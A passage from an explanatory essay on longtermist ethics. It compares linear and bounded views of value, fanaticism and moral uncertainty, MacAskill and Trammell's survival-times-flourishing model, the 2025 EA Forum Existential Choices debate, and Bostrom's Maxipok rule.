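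They add that being unsure about this is enough to make the expected gap large. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the best use is twice as good as a typical one and a 10% chance that it is a thousand times as good. The best use is then about 102 times as good on average. But this result depends on measuring everything in units of the typical use. If the best use counts as 1 instead, the typical use is worth 0.45 on average, so the expected gap is much smaller. The choice of unit also matters when people are unsure which moral view is right.

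In practice, even someone with a linear view might get diminishing returns from extra resources. For example, a total utilitarian might use them to try to create infinite value, starting with the most promising methods. Moorhouse and MacAskill leave this possibility for later work, but note that such a future would still have to aim at something very specific and unusual.

### Faster-than-linear views

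On a faster-than-linear view, twice the resources are worth more than twice as much. Someone who values connections between people might hold this view, since the number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the population. If value also grew with the square of resources, leaving half the galaxies idle would lose three quarters of the value. A year's delay would lose twice as much of the value as on a linear view, which is still less than one part in 2 billion.

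Moorhouse and MacAskill dismiss views on which value grows more than proportionally with resources as "ultra-fanatical", because they would justify a high risk of extinction for the chance to settle space slightly faster. Ships that travel 1% faster reach about 3% more galaxies. If settlement were otherwise certain, a linear view would justify a 2.9% risk of extinction to get those ships. The figure rises to 5.8% if value grows with the square of resources, and to 26% if it grows with the tenth power.

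If value doubled with every additional galaxy, a one-year delay, which loses about three galaxies, would eliminate seven eighths of the value. It would be worth accepting any extinction risk below 87.5% to avoid that delay. Views on which value grows steeply with resources can therefore fairly be called ultra-fanatical, but a view on which it grows slightly faster than linearly is only somewhat more reckless than a linear one.

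### Bounded views

On a bounded view, total value approaches a ceiling however many resources a civilization uses. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of bounded total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing and then applies a function that always rises but never passes a fixed limit. A simple function of this kind is

v = x/(x + 1),

where *x* is the number of star systems full of flourishing lives. One such system is worth 0.5, nine are worth 0.9, and a whole galaxy is worth 0.999999999998.

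If a common-sense utopia takes up one star system, its value is already half of this ceiling. A delay of 10 billion years would put 80% of the galaxies out of reach but lower the value of the future by only four parts in 10²². Waste hardly matters either, because a civilization that got a billionth of the possible value from each of 10²² stars would still have the equivalent of 10¹³ stars put to excellent use. Extinction would eliminate almost the full value of 1. With a ceiling this low, it makes sense to prioritize surviving and doing tolerably well.

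But the ceiling can't be too low. If the present world were already close to it, even a vast future would add little, and there would be much less reason to prevent extinction for the sake of that future.

A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked why anyone should choose a hard ceiling on value over a logarithm, which also gives diminishing returns but never stops growing. If value were proportional to the logarithm of the number of stars used, the Milky Way alone would provide about 53% of the best feasible value, and each tenfold cut in resources would reduce value by about 4.5% of that maximum. This seems a reasonable compromise between a linear view and a low ceiling, but a large enough prize could still justify a gamble at any odds, which is what a ceiling is mainly meant to prevent.

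### The case for a ceiling

*Beyond Existential Risk* grants that bounded views fit common intuitions better. Few people would give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. On a linear view, if the utopia uses one star out of 10²² and the better future uses all of them equally well, the gamble is about 10¹⁹ times as good as the guarantee. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of *No Easy Eutopia*, reports the same intuition even when the chance of the better future is 10%, but concludes that it is mistaken.

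Preferring such gambles at any odds is called fanaticism. On a fanatical view, no matter how good a guaranteed outcome is and how small the chance of winning a gamble, the gamble is better if its prize is large enough.

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show how hard fanaticism is to avoid. In their example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and reduces the chance of getting it by only 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living another day.

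Beckstead and Thomas call people who accept every swap reckless, and people who stop at some point timid, because they refuse an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The only other option is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Someone who ranks gambles by expected value is timid if they put an upper limit on value and reckless if they don't.

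Suppose the value of extra life has a ceiling, and *n* extra years are worth *n*/(*n* + 100) of it. The person should then take the first five swaps, which lead to a 99.5% chance of 100,000 years. They should refuse the sixth, even if the prize were a trillion years, because 100,000 years are already worth 99.9% of the ceiling.

Beckstead and Thomas find both results hard to accept. A reckless person would prefer the slightest chance of an infinite reward to any guaranteed finite reward. A timid person's decisions can depend on events in remote parts of space and time that they cannot influence.

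In Forethought's *The Saturation View*, MacAskill gives a principled reason to stop trading. Once most kinds of good experience are abundant, multiplying total wellbeing by ten would mostly add near-copies. But he thinks getting close to this ceiling on value would take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience. Common-sense utopia could fall far short of that, so believing in a ceiling favors focusing on survival only if a modest future could nearly reach it.

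### A ceiling on the value of the whole universe

Moorhouse and MacAskill's first reply to bounded views is about what the ceiling applies to, which is most naturally the value of the whole universe, including any aliens. If that value is x/(x + 1), where x is the number of flourishing star systems, adding one to an empty universe is worth 0.5, but adding one to a universe that already has 99 is worth only about 0.0001. The value of creating a flourishing society then depends on how well distant aliens are doing, which many people find absurd.

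This dependence also makes the view behave like a linear one. Any smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch, and humanity's whole future may account for only a very short stretch of the universe's total value. Suppose the rest of the universe already contains a thousand times as much value as humanity could ever add, and is halfway to the ceiling. If humanity used half its resources, it would achieve 50.01% of what it could have achieved with all of them. The shares of value lost to delay, extinction and misuse would therefore be almost exactly the same as on a linear view.

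Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove related results for the average view and for views on which extra lives add less and less value. Suppose ten billion people have a wellbeing of 1, and we can either raise them all to 2 or create 100 billion new people at 1.5. The average view favors raising them if nobody else exists. But if there is also a background population of more than about 4.3 billion unaffected beings whose wellbeing averages 0, creating the new people raises the overall average by more. With a large enough background population, the average view ranks options as a critical-level view would, with a critical level equal to the background's average wellbeing.

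Tarsney and Thomas argue that the real background population, which includes past people and animals, is much larger than today's human population. That may be enough for choices that affect billions of people, but not for choices about settling the galaxies, because the background has to be large compared with the populations at stake. Bostrom's estimate for a single supercluster was 10³⁸ lives per century. For choices on that scale, Moorhouse and MacAskill's reply depends on a vast number of beings existing elsewhere. They think this is very likely, since the universe may be far larger than the part we can observe.

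If the universe were infinite and contained infinite wellbeing, its value would already be at the upper limit under bounded total utilitarianism, and nothing humanity did could make it better. MacAskill's saturation view faces a version of this problem, and he suggests using infinitely small numbers to break ties between outcomes that would otherwise have equal value.

### A ceiling on the difference humanity makes

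A bounded view can avoid depending on aliens by capping the value of humanity's own contribution. Common-sense utopia would then be worth about the same whatever happens elsewhere. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that such views can rank an option higher even though it is worse for the universe as a whole.

For example, suppose the universe will be worth either 0 or 100 without us, with equal probability. One option adds 10 in either case, so the universe ends up at 10 or 110. A second option adds 111 if the universe would have been worth 0 and subtracts 89 if it would have been worth 100, so it ends up at 111 or 11. The second option gives equal chances of 11 and 111, which are slightly better than the first option's 10 and 110. But on a view that puts a low ceiling on the value of our contribution, adding 111 is only slightly better than adding 10, while subtracting 89 is a serious loss,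 so the first option is better.

If we accept this cost, we still have to decide how to combine good and bad. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider two methods.

**Separate aggregation** applies a limit to the total good and another to the total bad, then subtracts:

v = g/(g + 1) − b/(b + 1),

where *g* and *b* are the numbers of good and equally bad star systems. Imagine a civilization that fills 10²² star systems with flourishing lives, except for one that is full of misery. The good is worth almost exactly 1 and the bad star system subtracts 0.5, so the future is worth about 0.5. A second bad system would bring it down to about 0.33. A single flaw in 10²² parts is thus enough to keep the future from being better than half as good as the best. The same share of the world's wealth, about $400 trillion, would be four millionths of a cent.

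This method can even make expansion harmful. A one-star civilization is worth about 0.5 if one millionth of it is miserable. If it spreads to 10²² stars with the same proportion of misery, both the good and the bad come close to their limits, so its value falls almost to zero. Someone who accepts this view should worry far more about rare suffering than about unused galaxies.

**Joint aggregation** subtracts the bad from the good, then applies the limit to the result. If a million galaxies of flourishing exactly balance a million galaxies of misery, the future is worth 0, the same as extinction. Adding one happy star system raises its value to 0.5, and adding nine raises it to 0.9. Adding one miserable system instead would make it worse than extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this "scale tipping", and it seems wrong that a single star system could make such a difference to a future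 with a million galaxies of misery.

A commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* suggested avoiding scale tipping by defining value as average wellbeing multiplied by a function of population size that levels off. One extra star system would then barely change the average, so the balanced future's value would stay near zero. The person who replied called this neat and traced the simplest version to the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, but pointed out that value would still be linear in practice unless the formula applied only to humanity's contribution.

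Futures worse than extinction are a problem for both methods, because it is hard to believe that badness has a limit. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a solar system full of beings in agony, and a technology that would either end their civilization painlessly or make the hell ten times as large. If a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad, using the technology is worthwhile only if the chance of a painless end is above 90%. If badness had a limit and this hell were already close to it, even a small chance would justify using the technology, because enlarging the hell would make things only slightly worse.

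If value has a low upper limit but no lower limit, the worst feasible future could be some 10²² times as bad as the best one is good. A chance of that future greater than about one in 10²² would make humanity's survival bad in expectation, so a view that seemed to favor survival would instead favor extinction.

MacAskill regards very bad futures as the biggest problem for his saturation view. He would rather keep a floor on how bad a future can be and set it extremely low, so that the strange results arise only in cases with astronomical numbers of near-identical sufferers.

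These replies leave only a narrow range of bounded views on which survival clearly matters more than everything else. The ceiling must be low and apply to humanity's contribution alone, good and bad must largely offset each other before the ceiling applies, and badness must also have a limit. Each condition has a serious drawback, although it is also hard to accept the linear view's implication that it can be worth giving up utopia for a 0.1% chance of something better.

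### Uncertainty between moral views

Few people can be certain which of these views is correct. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider someone who divides their confidence equally among three versions of utilitarianism, each of which assigns values to four futures:

| View | Worst feasible future | Extinction | Common-sense utopia | Best feasible future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling or floor | −1 | 0 | 0.0001 | 1 |
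| Ceiling and floor | −1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Ceiling but no floor | −10,000 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

The simplest way to combine them is to average each column. Common-sense utopia then gets (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8) ÷ 3 = 0.533, so it is better than a 50–50 gamble between the best feasible future and extinction.

But averaging the columns assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is the same on all three views. Setting those points at 0 and 1 is only a convention. On the view without a ceiling, the best feasible future could be vastly better than any future could be on the bounded views.

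Moorhouse and MacAskill also compare the views in pairs. Twice as much suffering is twice as bad on both views without a floor, so the worst feasible future is plausibly equally bad on both. To make those two values equal, we multiply the whole first row by 10,000. The two views with a ceiling already assign the same values to everything between extinction and the best feasible future, so their rows stay as they are. The average value is now 3,334 for the best feasible future and 0.87 for common-sense utopia. If we set the value of the best feasible future to 1, common-sense utopia has fallen from 0.533 to 0.00026, even though the person's confidence in each view hasn't changed.

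The choice of method can also reverse a decision. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a cautious option with a daring one. The cautious option has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The daring option has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. If we give the near-best future and the dystopia the values of the table's best and worst futures, simple averaging scores the cautious option at 0.53 and the daring one at about −333. The pairwise method scores them at about 167 and about 1,667.

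A third method scales the views so that the value of possible futures varies by the same amount on each view. Using this method, Moorhouse and MacAskill calculate that the cautious option is slightly better.

They reject simple averaging partly because of what it implies about a discovery in astronomy. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than people had thought. On a view that puts no ceiling on value, that discovery made the best feasible future over a billion times better. If the value of the best feasible future must always be 1, a benefit of fixed size, such as saving a thousand lives, then counts for less than a billionth as much on that view as it did before. It would be odd if learning that the universe is enormous were a reason to almost ignore the moral view on which its size matters most. In the discussion of *How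 hard to achieve is eutopia?*, MacAskill called this way of comparing theories "a big mistake".

The pairwise method has the opposite problem, because the view with the largest stakes dominates. If the person had 1% confidence in the view without a ceiling and 99% in the two bounded views, common-sense utopia would still be worth less than 1% of the best feasible future. Beckstead and Thomas show that people who handle moral uncertainty by maximizing expected utility become reckless if they have any confidence in a reckless theory. *Beyond Existential Risk* raises a similar worry about theories on which the best uses of resources are ever more extreme. Unless our confidence in those theories falls as fast as their stakes rise, the expected value of the best future has no finite limit.

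Moorhouse and MacAskill also mention an argument for giving unbounded views less influence. Before knowing how large the universe was, someone with an unbounded view would have given up influence in smaller possible worlds, which might include ours, in exchange for more influence in the possible worlds that allowed the most value.

Moorhouse and MacAskill are tentative about how to compare theories, but they think the most plausible methods give unbounded views more weight in choices among good futures. That seems right if the only alternative is to assign every theory's best future a value of 1. But someone who rejects fanaticism has little reason to accept a method that makes their choices fanatical because of a 1% doubt that value is bounded.

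### The three losses under each view

The table shows how much of a best feasible future each loss would remove if everything else went perfectly. The bounded row uses x/(x + 1) for humanity's contribution and assumes the future contains nothing bad. Capping the value of the whole universe gives nearly the same results as the linear row if there is enough value elsewhere.

| How value grows | One-year delay | Extinction | Misuse: half the galaxies idle | Misuse: all but the Milky Way idle |
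|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 part in 5.5 billion | Everything | 50% | All but 1 part in 20 billion |
| With the square of resources | 1 part in 2.75 billion | Everything | 75% | All but 1 part in 4 × 10²⁰ |
| Doubling with each galaxy | About 87.5% | Everything | Almost everything | Almost everything |
| Bounded, with a low ceiling | About 2 parts in 10³² | Everything | 1 part in 10²² | About 2 parts in a trillion |

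## Comparing the three losses in numbers

Extinction would be a total loss on all of these views, but it may never happen, while some misuse is close to certain. A comparison therefore needs the probability of each loss as well as its size. In Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), MacAskill and Trammell approximate the expected value of the future as S × F, where S is the probability of Surviving this century and F is the Flourishing we can expect if we do.

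### Where the formula comes from

MacAskill and Trammell start by splitting expected value into what happens before 2100 and what happens afterward. Longtermists believe that the later part is far larger, so the model drops the earlier one. The later part depends on whether we get through this century:

EV = P(survive) × EV(if we survive) + P(don't survive) × EV(if we don't).

If we don't survive, the future is worth about 0, so the second half disappears. But a civilization that gets through this century could still die out in a later one. MacAskill and Trammell treat that case as worth about 0 too, because they expect nearly all value to lie in the very distant future. That leaves

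P(survive this century) × P(survive later centuries, if we survive this one) × EV(if we survive both).

They assume that nothing we do now changes the middle term. It then scales the value of every option equally and can't affect which is best, so they divide by it and get S × F. (If the chance of surviving later centuries were 50%, all the gains below would really be half as large, but their ratios would stay the same.)

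They admit that this assumption isn't strictly true, but they think relaxing it would strengthen their case. In their view, work that protects later centuries is more like work on F than work on S, and a world that has just escaped one catastrophe is more likely than most to face another. The model also requires that the value of different periods adds up and that F is positive, so that survival is better than extinction. Finally, it treats S and F as independent. If rescued worlds tend to be badly run, raising S is worth less than the formula implies.

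The definition of "about 0" is more awkward. It covers any future whose value is between minus one thousandth and plus one thousandth of the best feasible value. On the linear view, a common-sense utopia that could never grow past ten stars falls well inside that range, so it would count as a failure to survive if it became permanent by 2100. An AI takeover lowers S if the AIs produce nothing of value, but lowers F if they produce a little. Futures full of suffering also count toward F. MacAskill and Trammell concede that some of this is unintuitive. They considered separating futures that humans control from all others, but found the distinction too blurry.

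### A gap of 36 to 1

In their main example, S is 0.8 and F is 0.1, so the expected value of the future is 0.08. Removing all risk to survival would raise it to 0.1, a gain of 0.02. Raising F to 1 instead would bring it to 0.8, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as much. In general the two gains are F(1 − S) and S(1 − F), so the ratio between them is

S(1 − F) / (F(1 − S)).

This is above 1 whenever S is larger than F. With S at 0.95 and F at 0.05, it is 361. With S at 0.99 and F at 0.01, it is 9,801. At the other end of the range that MacAskill and Trammell find reasonable, S is 0.65, F is 0.5, and the ratio is only 1.9. (For the 9,801 case, their table gives the gains from solving each problem completely, 0.0001 and 0.9801, under a heading about solving 1% of it. Both figures should be 100 times smaller, which leaves the ratio unchanged.)

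Per percentage point, the gap narrows to 8 to 1, because one point of S adds 0.001 to expected value and one point of F adds 0.008. The two comparisons differ because the shortfall in F is larger, so 1% of it is 0.9 points, compared with 0.2 points for S. MacAskill and Trammell prefer to compare by share of the shortfall because that fits a standard method for ranking problems. Comparing by percentage point is easier to apply to a project that is expected to produce a definite improvement. MacAskill points out that, by the same arithmetic, raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating every risk to survival this century.

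Increasing either S or F by 1% increases their product by 1%. The gap arises because S can grow by at most a quarter, while F could in principle grow tenfold.

### Adding delay

The model has no term for delay, but Bostrom's assumption of steady value over a billion years supplies one. (Neither he nor MacAskill and Trammell made the calculation that follows.) Each year of delay loses a billionth of the expected value, which is

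0.08 × 10⁻⁹ = 8 × 10⁻¹¹.

A percentage point of S is then worth about 12.5 million years of delay, a little more than Bostrom's 10 million because survival is uncertain. A percentage point of F is worth about 100 million years. The table puts the gains side by side:

| Change | Gain in expected value |
|---|---|
| Starting one year earlier | 0.00000000008 |
| Starting 1,000 years earlier | 0.00000008 |
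| One percentage point of S | 0.001 |
| One percentage point of F | 0.008 |
| Removing all risk to survival | 0.02 |
| Raising F to 1 | 0.72 |

The first exchange rate is the same whatever F is. The second depends on F but not on S, because delay and misuse matter only if we survive. If F were 0.05, an increase of one percentage point in F would be a larger proportional improvement, worth about 200 million years of delay.

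If we count only receding galaxies, instead of using a billion-year horizon, the loss from a year's delay is 5.5 times smaller. A point of S is then equivalent to about 70 million years of delay, and a point of F to about 550 million.

These rates apply only to a delay that changes nothing else. If a year of waiting also raised F by one part in ten million, the gain would be 1,000 times the loss from the delay. If the model is right, the value of almost any real delay therefore depends mainly on how it affects S and F.

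### Why the larger problem may not be the better one to work on

A ratio of 36 compares what people would gain by solving each problem completely. Someone choosing a career or a donation needs to know what a little more effort would achieve, which also depends on neglectedness and tractability. Neglectedness is how little effort the problem already gets, and it matters because an extra dollar achieves more when few have been spent. Tractability is how much of the problem a given proportional increase in effort would solve. Multiplying scale, neglectedness and tractability gives the value of an extra dollar. For example, if two problems receive the same funding and one is 36 times as large, it is still the worse choice if progress on it is 100 times as hard.

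MacAskill and Trammell guess that the shortfall in F is about 100 times as large as the shortfall in S, and 10 to 100 times as neglected. They think survival is less neglected because most people badly want to stay alive. The US government values preventing one death at about $10 million when assessing safety measures. At that rate, avoiding a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that killed all Americans would be worth over $1 trillion to them. Nobody expects them to spend that much, but MacAskill and Trammell think visible danger would prompt some of that spending. They see no comparable demand for using distant galaxies well. *The case for trying to make good futures better*, an essay by a supporter, estimates that around ten people work specifically on reaching a near-best future.

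Low demand also makes the work harder. A single company or foundation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, but governments would have to agree on rules for dividing up space or protecting digital minds, perhaps against the interests of people now alive. Many of the decisions are also further in the future, so early work could turn out to be irrelevant. MacAskill and Trammell guess that F is 10 to 100 times less tractable than S. They call this their least certain figure and say it is probably where their case fails, if it does.

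They find the history of work on AI takeover most encouraging. A decade earlier, the problem had seemed hopelessly speculative to them, and there was almost nowhere to work or donate. Research and new organizations then made it tractable. They suggest starting with small versions of the distant problems, such as the rules for mining asteroids, which could set precedents for dividing up the stars. They also argue that vast differences in tractability are rare. Suppose each doubling of resources solves 10% of a typical problem. Solving 10% of a problem ten times less tractable would then take about a thousand times the resources, while a problem ten times more tractable would be almost completely solved after one doubling.

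MacAskill and Trammell say that the guesses for neglectedness and tractability roughly cancel, which leaves the factor of 100 for scale. Yet they conclude only that F is "at least in the same ballpark of priority" as S. Taken literally, their ranges imply that work on F is 10 to 1,000 times as valuable at the margin as work on S. The two would be equally valuable only if F were 1,000 to 10,000 times less tractable than S.

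The modest conclusion seems wiser than the one the arithmetic gives. The guesses aren't independent, since the same public indifference makes F both neglected and hard to improve. The estimate of scale also uses a much more demanding maximum for F than for S. S reaches 1 if no catastrophe happens, but F reaches 1 only if the average surviving future is as good as one we would now expect one time in 10,000. If the most anyone could do was double F to 0.2, the gain would be 0.08, which is four times the gain from perfect safety instead of 36 times.

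MacAskill and Trammell recommend substantial work on both. For an individual choosing a career, they expect that personal fit will often settle the matter.

### How much rests on the guess for F

The ratio is very sensitive to F, and reasonable people put F almost anywhere:

| F | Ratio if S = 0.1 | Ratio if S = 0.8 | Ratio if S = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 4 | 99 |
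| 0.1 | 1 | 36 | 891 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 396 | 9,801 |

The top row fits the view that value has a low upper limit, so a modest good future is already close to the best possible. On that view, survival is the larger problem unless it is already nearly assured. The lower rows are easier to defend on the linear view.

There is better outside evidence about S than about F, which depends on moral judgments as well as on events and for which nobody has comparable forecasts. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), MacAskill cites two estimates of the risk of extinction this century, about 4% from the forecasting site Metaculus and 1% from a survey of skilled forecasters. He also cites Ord's 16% for all existential catastrophes, which gives a ratio of 47 when F is 0.1. MacAskill grants that his argument fails for people who think catastrophe is very likely.

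F is an average, so if no possible future is worse than extinction, even a small chance of an excellent one sets a minimum for F. For example, a 5% chance of a future worth 0.9 or more makes F at least 0.045. Someone who believes F is 0.01 must think the chance of such a future is about 1% or less, or that it is offset by the chance of futures worse than extinction.

MacAskill rightly suggests that giving some weight to extreme ratios could push the expected ratio above a person's median estimate, but when F is uncertain, the expected ratio is a poor guide to what to do. Suppose S is 0.8 and F is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.01. The two ratios are 0.4 and 396, which average about 198. But the expected gain from removing all risk to survival is 0.091, and the expected gain from perfecting the future is 0.436, which is less than five times as much. The ratio of 396 is so large because survival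 is worth almost nothing when F is 0.01, so it is a poor measure of how much an improvement in F would add on average.

### The Existential Choices debate

In March 2025, five months before the supplement appeared, the EA Forum spent a week debating the same choice. In *Discussion Thread*, Tremlett (2025) asked readers whether, at the margin, reducing the chance of "our" extinction was better than increasing the value of futures where we survive. "Our" meant Earth-originating intelligent life, so a world where conscious AIs replaced humanity and lived well would count as survival.

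This made extinction much less likely than the catastrophes that reduce S. In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), Moorhouse put the chance of total extinction this century at well under 1%, since he struggled to imagine an AI disaster that left no AIs behind. MacAskill put the chance of passing the point of no return at 1–5%, for instance if a disaster killed humans and most other mammals and no new civilization ever evolved. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a global halt to advanced AI, put the risk of extinction at about 90% without an enforced ban. He expected superintelligence to wipe out all life and thought the AIs themselves probably wouldn't matter morally. A participant in the *Discussion Thread*, who thought AIs would probably survive, put the risk at about 1%.

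The ratio depends heavily on whether AI takeover counts against S or F. Suppose that, of the 20% risk in the main example, 19 percentage points are worthless AI takeovers and one is literal extinction. Counting the takeovers against F instead of S raises S to 0.99 and lowers F to about 0.08. This increases the ratio from 36 to over 1,100, even though the risks are unchanged. MacAskill and Trammell say they count worthless takeovers against S because they don't want to win the argument by reclassifying them. At the symposium, MacAskill proposed splitting the choice four ways instead: making sure there is a future at all, improving futures that humans control, improving futures that AIs control, and making human control more likely.

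Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker, gave the lowest estimate of future value. He expected a spacefaring civilization to achieve about 0.0001% of all possible value, because it would fill space with copies of human minds and useful digital workers instead of putting the same energy to far more valuable uses. On that estimate, adding one percentage point to the chance of using 1% of the universe perfectly would be worth 100 times as much as preventing extinction.

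MacAskill replied that so low a figure is hard to maintain for anyone who is unsure of it. People might converge on the right values, a fair number might come to share John's, or he might get much of what he wanted by trading. John then tried out a 1-in-30 chance that people who reason as he does end up with similar values, and supposed that one in 20 of the elite would become such people. Together these give his values an expected 1/600 of all resources, more than 1,600 times his original estimate. He had made the numbers up, but he said the exercise left him a bit less pessimistic. (His original figure also sits oddly with MacAskill and Trammell's model. If the best feasible future achieves most of the possible value, a future worth 0.0001% of it is close enough to 0 to count as not surviving.)

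John also argued that F could be the bigger problem even if extinction were likely. In his example, the risk of extinction is 90% and the best future is 1,000 times as good as the default one. He concluded that preventing extinction would be the better choice only if it were ten times as tractable, but with S at 0.1 and F at 0.001, the formula gives 111 times. Colbourn answered that nobody gets the best future without first learning to align superintelligence (make it pursue the goals people intend), and that nobody has shown this to be possible even in theory. If he is right, work on F does nothing until S is secure.

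Most of the disagreement, though, was about tractability. One voter, Buck, thought improving good futures was probably more important but much less tractable, and several others voted for preventing extinction on similar grounds. Zach Groff suspected that the difference in tractability wasn't so large, and thought improving the future was more reliably good than prolonging it. Others doubted the argument from neglectedness. Tremlett objected that the $10 million figure is meant for small decisions and can't be used to work out what people would pay to prevent extinction. Another reader asked whether the left, libertarians and environmentalists weren't already trying to improve the future. Derek Shiller answered that they mostly assume the world will keep working as it has for the past 50 years, and that few of them are planning for radical new technology.

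David Manheim made the fullest case against tractability in *...but is increasing the value of futures tractable?* (2025). He argued that the likely causes of extinction are well known, and that people can at least avoid bringing them about. But he argued that nobody knows as much about how to guide a civilization over centuries, and that most attempts would probably help in some futures and do harm in others. John replied that people could build powerful AI agents with stable, well-understood goals, and that these agents would then determine what happens everywhere they could reach. Manheim pointed out that this requires solving AI alignment, which most people would class as preventing existential catastrophe.

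The philosopher Andreas Mogensen asked whether improvements would last. Extinction is permanent, while changes to values and institutions tend to fade unless something locks them in. MacAskill thought lock-in this century quite a bit more likely than extinction, but Mogensen was inclined to think extinction at least as likely. In the model, with S at 0.8 and F at 0.1, a one-point improvement in F needs a one-in-eight chance of lasting to be worth as much as a one-point improvement in S.

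## Whether avoiding existential catastrophe should be the only aim

Bostrom's own advice doesn't require an estimate of F. His Maxipok rule is to "maximize the probability of an 'OK outcome'", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. In 2003 he had already told utilitarians to make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four".

Maxipok applies only when people act out of impersonal concern for humanity as a whole. It is neutral between direct methods, such as asteroid defense, and indirect ones. Bostrom describes it as at best "a rule of thumb or a prima facie suggestion", and much of the later debate is about how far that description defends it against objections.

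### An early challenge

Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, replied that Bostrom had shown how much the long-term future matters, but not that preventing existential catastrophe is the best way to improve it. Some actions permanently change the course of history without preventing or causing such a catastrophe. The US Constitution was one of these "trajectory changes", because its framers could easily have written a different document and it is now hard to amend, whereas Edison's light bulb wasn't, because somebody else would soon have invented it.

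Beckstead granted that preventing extinction would do far more good than improving social norms so that the future goes one millionth better. But the bigger problem isn't always the better one to work on, so he proposed judging actions by their expected effect on the future's whole trajectory.

Skeptical readers asked for an example of a foreseeable, irreversible change that would lose a great deal without being an existential catastrophe. Beckstead agreed that a change in values could qualify and tentatively added three other possibilities. A civilization might divide its early resources according to wealth, leaving little to the people who would use them best. It might keep an unfair law forever because repealing it required a supermajority that never formed. Or it might keep a poor technical standard because switching cost too much, though he expected this loss to be extremely small.

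Bostrom answered that anyone can make a principle more correct by weakening it, until only "maximize expected good" is left and the philosopher has achieved "perfect sterility". He added that getting stuck forever in a radically suboptimal state already counts as an existential catastrophe. That concept, on which Maxipok depends, is most useful, he wrote, if likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. It is less useful if their value varies continuously, and he conceded that differences in global values and coordination might have such effects.

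### Existential impact and trajectory impact

*Beyond Existential Risk*, which MacAskill wrote with Guive Assadi, makes this dependence precise. It splits the expected value that an action adds into two parts:

(Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb).

Here *x* is the action, and *b* is a baseline in which someone wastes the same time or money. P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. K is the expected value of the future if we avoid it, on a scale where a future after a catastrophe is worth 0. The first part, (Px − Pb)Kb, is the action's existential impact, the value it adds by making catastrophe less likely. The second part, Px(Kx − Kb), is its trajectory impact, the value it adds by making the surviving future better.

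Reducing the risk of extinction can also make the future less valuable. MacAskill and Assadi imagine that advanced bioweapons give small terrorist groups the power to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently increase authoritarian control, which would make the future 5% less valuable at every later time.

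Suppose that bioterrorism is the only threat, and let the surviving future be worth 1 without the world government. Then Pb is 0.99, Px is 1, Kb is 1 and Kx is 0.95, so the government's effect is

(0.01 × 1) + (1 × −0.05) = −0.04.

The world government lowers expected value from 0.99 to 0.95, but under Maxipok we should still choose it because it makes catastrophe less likely. With these numbers, it would be worth having only if it removed a risk of more than 5%.

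The example works because the loss is moderate. If the surviving future were worth 0.1 of a best feasible future, a 5% reduction would lower that to 0.095. Hardly anyone would call that an existential catastrophe, but the reduction outweighs a 1% chance of losing everything.

The split between survival and a better trajectory depends partly on which is counted first. If an action raises the chance of survival from 10% to 50% and the value of surviving from 0.2 to 0.8, the total gain is 0.38. The formula attributes 0.08 of this to survival and 0.30 to the better trajectory. Counting the better trajectory first would attribute 0.32 to survival and only 0.06 to the better trajectory. The order hardly matters for small changes, but for large improvements nobody can say in general how much of the gain comes from reducing existential risk.

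A rule of thumb can survive one counterexample, so MacAskill and Assadi test a version of Maxipok that allows small exceptions. Under this version, any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best on existential impact in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future. For instance, an action that achieves 90% of the greatest possible overall impact might have to achieve at least 88% of the greatest possible existential impact. If this were true, someone who considered only existential risk would rarely miss much.

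### What Dichotomy would justify

MacAskill and Assadi think the best defense of Maxipok is a claim they call Dichotomy. On this view, the difference humanity makes to the value of the universe will almost certainly be either close to zero or close to one high value, and no action can produce a future outside those two clusters.

Suppose every surviving future is worth between 0.999 and 1, and every catastrophe leaves a future worth about 0. Improving a surviving future can add at most 0.001, while raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds about 0.01. The world-government case couldn't arise, because no surviving future could be 5% worse than another.

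The clusters have to be very narrow for this to work. Suppose the value of surviving futures ranged only from 0.95 to 1, and the most anyone could do about existential risk were to cut it by a tenth of a percentage point. Moving the surviving future from the bottom of its cluster to the top would then be worth about 50 times as much as that cut in risk. MacAskill and Assadi grant defenders of Maxipok the assumption that differences within a cluster are negligible and call it fairly innocuous, which seems generous.

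They find Dichotomy implausible at first sight, because a dictator with permanent control of the world could aim for the best possible future, the worst possible one or anything in between. But there are three serious arguments for it.

Bostrom suggests that many sufficiently good civilizations would approach the best path over time. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which either captures a passing object or lets it escape. On this view, a civilization good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve perhaps 90%. MacAskill and Assadi reply that a dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments so as not to be persuaded by them.

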